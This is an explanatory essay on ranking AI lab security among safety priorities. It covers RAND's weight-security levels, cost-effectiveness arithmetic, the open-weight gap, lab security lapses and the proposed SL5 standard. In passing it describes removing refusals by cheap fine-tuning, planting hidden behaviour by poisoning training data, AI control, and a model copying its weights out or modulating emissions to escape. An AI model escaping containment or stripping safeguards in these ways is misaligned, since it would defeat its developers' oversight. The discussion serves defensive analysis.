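# How high lab security should rank among AI safety priorities

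## What is lab security, and what does it mean to rank it?

Lab security is the protection of the strongest AI models, and of the knowledge behind them, from theft and tampering. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are often called frontier labs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and a lab stores them as a file that criminals, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from doing large-scale harm, think that protecting this file deserves more money and talent than almost anything else in the field. Others answer that companies will pay for security anyway, or that advocates overlook its side effects on competition between firms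 and between states.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes (four tokens make about three words). At those prices, a thief who spent 1% of GPT-4's training cost on running a copy would get more than a hundred billion words out of it. Newer models have since overtaken both, but prices would have to change enormously to close that gap.

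Besides the file, a thief needs chips and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the numbers fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the file because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many staff have to know it. RAND notes that a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. So in practice the remaining hurdle is chips.

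A stolen copy of a model's weights performs exactly as well as the original. When customers use a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor their requests, block some of them and close accounts. The developer can do none of this when the copy runs on a thief's machines, and it cannot recall the file. However, the thief's chips limit how much work the copy can do at once, and the weights do not include the recipe for training a better model.

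Abilities also spread without theft. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. RAND leaves these aside because guarding particular copies of a public file is pointless; the decision that matters is whether to publish at all. In distillation, a competitor sends a strong model many questions through the paid service and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the model's abilities without moving its weights. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of 38 ways to attack a model, and some of its recommended measures, such as capping queries from one set of credentials, apply to it. But even a lab with perfectly guarded servers is open to distillation as long as it sells access.

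### Methods, code and tampering

Labs' secrets also include the techniques and design know-how that make models better, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who can see it. The strictest measures affect everyday work, with isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work.

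Tampering is a separate danger from theft. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) uses the definition of information security from the US standards agency NIST, which covers "disruption, modification, or destruction" as well as unauthorised access. An intruder who altered training data or code might plant a hidden behaviour in a model without stealing anything. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sabotage alone would be enough for catastrophe. RAND's 2024 study left tampering out of its scope, and its catalogue of attacks omits the poisoning of training data because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. Many defences work against both theft and tampering, such as giving fewer people access, checking suppliers, and regularly comparing systems against a known clean state.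 But protecting weights well against theft does not show that nobody has tampered with them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to stop the corresponding class, and it includes everything required at the levels below.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Who that includes | Examples of what RAND lists for it |
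|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones running completely untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted operations | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
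| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount such operations more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most | Outside production use, weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

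RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that someone "could plausibly" claim SL5. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed more about the higher levels, so SL4 and SL5 define the attackers more clearly than the measures needed to stop them. RAND also did not decide which level any given model needs. The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of detailed requirements for the top level, takes its terminology from RAND's 2024 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a parallel scale for training methods, ISL1 to ISL5, which is easy to confuse with RAND's.

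### Where the next dollar does most good

A ranking of priorities could be a list of the largest dangers. In the argument over lab security it usually means something narrower: where one more person or one more dollar would do most good, given what everyone else is already doing. The main rivals for those people and dollars are alignment research and AI governance. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to check that they really do. AI governance works on the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. (The border is loose, since lobbying for a law on lab security is governance work.)

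The usual tool for such comparisons comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the question into three quantities. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. They multiply, because the intermediate units cancel:

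good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Neglectedness earns its place through diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar finds worse ones.

An invented example shows how this can overturn a ranking by size. Problem A is ten times as large as problem B. A receives $1 billion a year and B receives $10 million, and doubling either budget would solve 1% of that problem. An extra million dollars raises A's budget by 0.1% and solves about 0.001% of A. The same million raises B's budget by 10% and solves about 0.1% of B. B is one tenth the size, but the million solves a hundred times as large a share of it, so the money does ten times as much good in B.

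Now suppose a second donor was about to give B that same million. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. The first donor's gift has very little, beyond freeing the second donor to spend elsewhere. EA Forum Wiki's *Counterfactual reasoning* calls the underlying idea replaceability, and warns that such comparisons often stay uncertain even afterward. In lab security, an obvious candidate for the second donor is the company that owns the file and paid to train it.

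The company's role also makes neglectedness awkward to measure. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and corrects for everyone else's contribution when it estimates tractability. A lab's own security team falls in between, since it works full-time on preventing theft but for commercial reasons. If charitable grants came to $10 million and company budgets to $1 billion (invented figures again), the choice of which to count would change the neglectedness estimate by a factor of a hundred. Either choice can lead to the right answer if people adjust tractability to match, but in informal arguments they often don't.

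Rankings can also mislead when they compare a narrow problem with a broad one. 80,000 Hours points out that narrow problems tend to rank higher; for example, fighting malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. Comparing the protection of model weights at a few companies with all alignment research has the same flaw. It would be fairer to compare the best available security project with the best available alignment project.

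Finally, the value of the next dollar is a poor guide to how much money a problem needs in total. *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines two people who disagree about a risk. The first thinks each additional worker is ten times as useful as the second does. Yet the second probably wants humanity to spend about 10,000 times as much, because the first expects a small number of extra people to be enough. Similarly, someone may believe that protecting labs against states will take billions of dollars and still advise a small donor to fund something else. Someone else may believe that a few dozen well-placed security specialists would do most of the good, and rank funding them first.

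### How security entered the AI safety agenda

The case for security as an AI safety career goes back at least to Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. They feared that theft would put advanced AI in the hands of malicious or careless actors, and that it would intensify races and leave too little time for alignment research. Open Philanthropy had been trying since February 2018 to hire a full-time security expert to help its grantees, without success, because good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that only about 3 to 15 such specialists were needed at the time, mostly in AI. They thought a specialist could do a lot of good if they were better than whoever would otherwise have had the job, or understood the particular dangers of AI better. In 2022 Ladish,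 then on Anthropic's security team, and Heim, a governance researcher, argued that safe development would need "extraordinary" security effort, because state hackers would target the labs and modern AI depends on a lot of software and hardware that is very hard to secure. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (April 2023) brought the idea into mainstream career advice.

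RAND published an interim report the same year and the full study in May 2024, giving companies and officials a scale they could cite where before there had been only a general worry. Soon afterwards the argument reached a much wider public through *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought, and that fixing this was perhaps the most important thing anyone could do then to help AI go well. Much of his case rested on the claim that a theft at the wrong time would wipe out the lead that gives careful developers time to work on safety.

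## Would stolen weights undo other AI safety work?

Besides a lost lead, Aschenbrenner worried about theft by terrorist groups and rogue states. If they can steal a model, he wrote in Situational Awareness, then "all of our handwringing and protective measures are for naught". On this view, the value of other safety work depends on security, because testing a model, monitoring its users and planning a careful release all rely on the lab holding the only copy.

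### How theft would cancel the safeguards

Much of the protection around a closed model runs on the developer's servers, outside the weights. Developers monitor requests, ban accounts and run classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag dangerous requests and answers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these safeguards all depend on control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. A developer loses the same control when someone steals them.

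Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had run a stolen copy on their own machines, Anthropic would not have seen what they were doing.

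Theft also undermines careful release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that testing a model before release does little to prevent theft. A developer can stop outside misuse of a released model by taking it offline, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights. Even a model that a lab shelves as too dangerous to release is still worth stealing.

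A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its trained refusal of harmful requests. But a thief can remove it by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened safety behaviour even when the examples were harmless, so a thief might remove some of it by accident. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen examples and minutes of fine-tuning can be enough, and that techniques against such tampering remain insufficient.

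These experiments mostly used open-weight models, some of them now old. They are still the closest evidence available, because nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report says stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer that plans to publish a model can filter dangerous material out of the training data and check what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used some of these techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The developer of a closed model may have skipped such precautions because it expected the model to stay on its servers.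 A thief, unlike a company, also has no reputation or customers to lose.

Closed models can lose their refusals without any theft, because many companies let customers fine-tune a model through the paid service. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. Although this is a fair objection about refusals, a company can still shut down a customer's fine-tuned version but not a stolen copy.

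### The argument as a formula

Let p be the probability that a dangerous actor steals a critical model. Let A be the chance of a good outcome if no theft happens, and B the chance of a good outcome after a theft. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

V = (1 − p)A + pB

If p = 0.5, A = 0.8 and B = 0.4, then V = 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Better security that cuts p by 0.1 raises V by 0.04, to 0.64. Alignment or governance work that raises A by 0.1 raises V by 0.05, to 0.65, so it helps slightly more than security here. If B is 0 instead, meaning a theft always ends badly, the same cut in p raises V by 0.08, while the same improvement in A still raises it by 0.05.

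More generally, lowering p by one unit is worth A − B, and raising A by one unit is worth 1 − p. With p and A as above, security ranks higher whenever B is below 0.3. So the ranking can depend on the value of B, which people in this debate seldom state.

When B is 0, the formula reduces to V = (1 − p)A, so security multiplies A and is worth less when A is small. If A is only 0.2, cutting p by 0.1 raises V by just 0.02, because the model would probably bring disaster even in its owner's hands. People who expect alignment to fail therefore have less reason to care about theft than people who expect it to succeed.

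One writer on an AI safety forum went further than Aschenbrenner, claiming that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading lab can't stop critical models from leaking to careless actors. In the formula, this is the case where p is close to 1, so V is close to B and work that raises only A adds almost nothing to V. But theft would cancel all other safety work only if B were 0 and no work could raise it.

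Another commenter called the claim "somewhat overstated" for a reason involving B. If making an AI system safe reduces its performance only slightly, and attacking is not much easier than defending, careful developers could compete with whoever runs the stolen model, and even with AI systems that have escaped control. If they started with most of the world's chips, they might hope to keep most of the power. The commenter still agreed that people underrate securing weights, and thought it plausibly the most important thing to work on next. A third participant objected that several other problems, such as a failure to align very powerful AI (a low A in the formula), are each big enough to ruin everything on their own.

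The formula leaves out some things that matter for a ranking. It compares equal steps in p and A without accounting for how hard each step is to achieve. It treats all thieves alike, although B surely depends on who has the weights. It also leaves out a benefit of security unrelated to theft. Aschenbrenner called security the first line of defence against misaligned AI, since a model trying to escape has to get past the same barriers from the inside. METR likewise lists AI agents that copy their own weights off company hardware among the dangers that exist before release. If security helps contain such a model, it raises A as well as lowering p, and the examples above understate its value.

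### Which safety work survives a theft

The examples also left out that some alignment and governance work raises B as well as A. If a share s of an improvement in A carries over to B, raising A by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × (1 − p + ps). With p at 0.5, work that carries over completely is worth 0.1, twice as much as work that a theft would completely undo. Even if B starts at 0, raising A by 0.1 is worth more than cutting p by 0.1 once s exceeds 0.6.

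The forum writer who made the strong claim accepted this distinction, arguing that safety techniques would help after a theft only if they gave the model properties that careless actors are unlikely to reverse. Alignment might qualify, and so might unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular dangerous knowledge. Refusals and AI control would not qualify. AI control is a set of methods an operator uses to get useful work out of a model it does not trust, such as having another model check its actions, and a thief may not bother to use them.

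Stealing a model's weights would not undo alignment research, because the published papers would remain available and the original lab would still have its own model. Thieves could use that research too, and they would have a selfish reason to, since a state that steals a model for its army presumably wants the model to obey. But a thief in a hurry might not take the time to apply it.

A particular stolen model's alignment would probably survive in part. A thief who removes refusals in order to write malware has no reason to remove the model's honesty towards its operator. Qi and colleagues' findings on harmless fine-tuning suggest that a thief could still weaken that honesty by accident, but their experiments concerned the safety training that makes a model refuse requests, not deeper tendencies such as whether it tries to deceive the people running it. Even if those tendencies survived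 perfectly, they would only reduce the risk of the model slipping out of human control. They would also make it a more reliable tool for a terrorist. How high B is therefore depends on whether someone worries more about AI systems acting on their own or about people using them to do harm.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better against misuse, because a thief cannot switch on an ability the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The model may also lose some useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise names better "tamper resistance" as a key goal of curating training data for open-weight models. This approach looks promising for biological weapons, since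 a lab can leave out a fairly narrow set of texts and still sell a good assistant. It looks harder to apply to hacking, because finding flaws in software is close to what companies pay a coding model to do.

Only defences outside the labs are wholly unaffected by a theft. If companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, the screening works the same way whether a customer got help from Claude, a downloaded model or a stolen one. Offline backups let a hospital recover from an attack regardless of which model wrote the malicious code. Bengio and colleagues group these measures under "societal resilience", along with vaccine stockpiles and early detection of outbreaks. They find current efforts uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI-related harm. These defences therefore set a minimum for B, but its size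 is unknown.

Theft would also weaken some governance measures more than others. A law that makes companies test their models would not bind a thief, but limits on who can buy large numbers of advanced chips affect thieves as well as companies. The optimistic commenter's hopes depended on careful developers starting with more computing power for the same reason.

Together, these cases make B = 0 hard to defend as a general assumption. It is most plausible when a capable, hostile group with plenty of chips misuses the model in a field where the world outside the labs has few defences. It is least plausible when a thief wants a working assistant and leaves most of the model unchanged.

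### What theft adds when open models are only months behind

Anyone can already download a capable model and strip its safeguards, and often someone else has already stripped them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model with its refusals removed. The added risk from a theft depends on how much more capable the best closed models are than these.

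Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In July AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page showed that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on a cyber version of the index.

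| Who measured, and when | What they compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
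| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would meet.

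The true gap may be larger than the averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train towards. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests of Chinese models may use third-party providers whose versions perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap on those tests.

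A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The open models in its July study matched closed models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide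 margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Someone who had stolen one of those leading models would have had hacking ability that no open-weight model offered.

A stolen model does not improve, so the thief's advantage over people with open-weight models shrinks as those models catch up. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects attackers to learn little from the weights alone about how to build a successor, unless the model has absorbed that knowledge, for example because the lab trained it on internal documents. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the lab's research secrets too. On the forum, one critic of the multiplier argument concluded that a thief will always be behind in several ways. Another participant replied that the thief could take the weights as soon as training ends, perhaps well before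 the public sees the model.

The lag is a problem for the multiplier argument. Suppose a stolen model gives criminals some new power, and an open-weight model offers everyone the same power six months later. If the world can cope with that, a thief's head start may do real damage but is unlikely to ruin everything, so B is not far below A. If the world can't cope, A was already low, and security has only delayed the trouble. If open models have already lowered A to 0.45 and B is 0.4, cutting p by 0.1 gains only 0.005, an eighth of the gain in the first example.

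Open-weight models are already capable enough to make this a real concern. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download without stealing it, had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The August 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

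The difficulty is smaller than it looks if a few months matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A theft takes away that time against the thief, who may be the attacker they most need to prepare for. Aschenbrenner makes a more extreme version of this argument. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not have helped China much, but he feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were starting to speed up progress. A rival could put it to work at once and erase the careful developers' lead. Because it would help build its successor, the thief's advantage would not end when open-weight models caught up with the stolen model.

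The estimated gap of four to seven months is based on open-weight developers that still release their best models. If they stopped once the models became dangerous enough, by choice or because governments made them, the gap would grow and a stolen copy would be more valuable. The published figures also mostly compare release dates, but a lab can hold a finished model for some time before anyone outside knows what it can do. For that model, the gap is longer than any in the table, and no one outside the lab has begun to prepare for it.

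## How well protected are the weights now, and can the gap be closed?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. A lab at SL3 can probably keep out criminal gangs but can't rely on keeping out government hackers. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately replied to its questions.

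### Evidence behind the rating

Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has since looked into how both companies protect their models, made a similar judgement under her own name. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. An assessor without that access can read a company's policies and talk to people who know it, but cannot test whether the controls work, and so may overlook strong defences as easily as weak ones.

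However, Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about the threat from states. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, covers the appendix on weight security. Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists (political hackers). It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that attack through new chains of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. So the claim that the labs cannot reliably stop a capable state does not depend on the Financial Times' unnamed sources.

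It is less clear whether Anthropic reaches SL3, because that level covers insiders as well as criminals. If some of Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" are the industrial spies and disgruntled employees in RAND's definition, the company would fall just short, as the Financial Times reported. One critic on an AI safety forum thought that excluding these insiders was a larger exception than it sounds. The critic counted hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to get at Anthropic's weights, and said the company's policy treats some people who don't work there as insiders.

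The August report lists ten controls on the weights. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to the weights, and makes staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how much each control achieves. The coverage of the Financial Times story includes no comparable self-assessment by OpenAI, and the rating for OpenAI is based on the two unnamed sources and Rosen.

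Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons described as plausible on rud.is. The company keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies. AI models improve attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. And as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

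### Lapses on record

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned about the break-in only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The second case involved a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including this one. The key worked on Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access by cancelling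 the key.

Another lapse in the same period did not involve theft, but it shows how long a missing control can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A security control can fail silently in the same way, and nobody may notice until a thief has exploited the gap.

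None of these lapses was a theft of weights. The International AI Safety Report found that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed one, and the three accounts of the Financial Times story a year later mention none. The closest public case is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted them online. But Meta had chosen to share them widely, and LLaMA was not the strongest model of its time.

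The absence of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model than that states haven't. A criminal group would probably try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom, and either would attract attention. An intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim may not notice it because copying a file leaves the original in place. A lab that did notice might not announce it, just as OpenAI said nothing publicly about a lesser break-in for 15 months.

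### What it takes to reach SL3

RAND's 2024 study identifies 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as stealing a password or exploiting a known flaw that the company has been slow to fix. Others involve people (bribery, blackmail, or having an agent apply for a job), suppliers, or physical break-ins. The most exotic include picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off.

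RAND estimated how likely each of its five classes of attacker, defined partly by budget, would be to succeed by each route. These estimates are expert judgements, and no one could test them directly without attacking a lab. A leading criminal group would be roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a capable state would use about a hundred people for a year and up to $10 million, and a top-priority one about a thousand people for several years and up to $1 billion. Many routes that ordinary professionals can use are cheap to close, while large stocks of zero-days are mostly limited to states. But a thief needs only one route to work, so closing 30 of the 38 may not help much if the attacker is good at the other eight.

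RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out a plan for reaching the middle level. It specifies 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security measures, to counter 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months.

That is encouraging for SL3. If the labs are already just below that level and adopt the plan, they could meet it during 2027, and well-organised criminals would then find the weights very hard to steal. But the estimate is for a company that commits to the work, and one that treats it as a side project may take much longer. SL3 also doesn't help much against the thieves who worry people most. The attacker that SL5 must stop has about a thousand times the budget of the one SL3 must stop.

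### What SL5 would require

The most detailed public account of the top level is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together labs and security experts, released as version 0.1 in March 2026. It covers only the measures that a lab must begin years in advance. Along with the weights, it treats research secrets, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out as critical assets.

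Under the standard, a lab would develop and run its most sensitive models on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The weights would stay in sealed parts of that network called weight enclaves, where only programs that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run. Researchers could not type code directly into an enclave. They would run experiments elsewhere on the network, where the rules are looser.

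Physical limits on outgoing data are the most distinctive part of the design. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap how much data can leave per second, whatever the software does. If a model's file takes up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second (both figures are invented), copying the file would take about 231 days. If a thief first shrank the file to a quarter of its size by rounding the numbers, the copy would still take nearly two months. The same cap would let out about 25,000 tokens of text each second, which is plenty for a research team. The cap works because a model is so much larger than its answers, and the proposal warns that labs would need other controls if that stopped being true.

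This protection does not depend on anyone noticing the theft, but it creates other problems. An enclave must sit in a single building, and anything too large for the cap has to travel to another enclave on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly, so this rule may make such training infeasible, according to the paper. The paper's speculative alternative is for the sites to exchange updates once a day by courier.

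Chips need protection as well, because a model's weights have to be readable while a chip is calculating with them. An AI chip normally sits inside a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it work, and a hacker who controls the host may be able to read what passes through. The standard calls for a chip that holds its own secret keys, decrypts data only internally, blocks the host from its memory, encrypts everything it sends to other chips, and resists physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but their memory protection relies on the host's main processor, and Nvidia's security claims exclude physical attacks. An attacker could also string together operations that the lab has approved individually into a sequence that leaks the weights. The standard describes two promising ways to prevent this, one of them from a 2024 research design, and says that current implementations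 lack any such mechanism.

The buildings would follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Every entrance would have two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind someone else. Cabinets holding the weights would need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The proposal mentions that a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages out.

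Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people would also have to authorise operations on the weights. People at the highest level would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

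### The parts that take years

A lab can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot add a security feature to a finished chip. The standard therefore calls for labs to negotiate with chip makers while a new chip is still being designed. Buildings take time to plan and construct, and a lab needs trained investigators and legal advice before it can vet its first employee. Privacy laws may also limit how labs in California and Illinois monitor staff.

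The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It chose those years because of automated AI research. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Aschenbrenner feared the theft of this kind of model most. But if Amodei's guess is right, such a model could exist by January 2028, and a lab that met the task force's target in 2029 would have left it without SL5 protection for a year or more.

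Version 0.1 leaves three large questions open. The first is whether a private company can vet people well enough to face a determined foreign intelligence service, or whether it would need government help and perhaps new legal powers. The second is whether even several layers of encryption can secure a long-distance link between sites against a state. The third is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in the data a lab brings in from outside. An appendix adds smaller questions, including whether suitable chips will arrive in time and how low to set the cap on outgoing data. Version 0.1 also contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, although much of the design would help contain a model that tried to copy itself out.

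### Is the problem tractable?

Jeffrey Ladish, whose 2022 essay with Heim made an early case for security at AI labs, calls it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new science. Much of the SL5 Standard supports this view, since its requirements come largely from existing government documents. Officials have worked in windowless rooms under two-person rules for decades. In alignment, by contrast, researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

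His claim holds better for theft than for tampering. The standard says that recognising malicious training data requires "breakthroughs" and that the best current measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so defending against tampering needs new science. But a poisoned document mainly threatens the behaviour of the next model, and even if one got through, the cap on outgoing data would still hinder theft of the weights. The size of the weights file gives defenders an advantage they lack with most secrets, including a lab's training methods, which an employee can memorise.

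A problem can be very hard to solve even if it needs no new science. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a government clearance, copied a huge collection of secret documents from the US National Security Agency, even though the agency could vet people more thoroughly than any private company. Two-person rules and bandwidth caps would make a theft like his much harder at an AI lab, but they would not stop two colleagues who worked together, or a spy whose job included carrying the encrypted drives between buildings.

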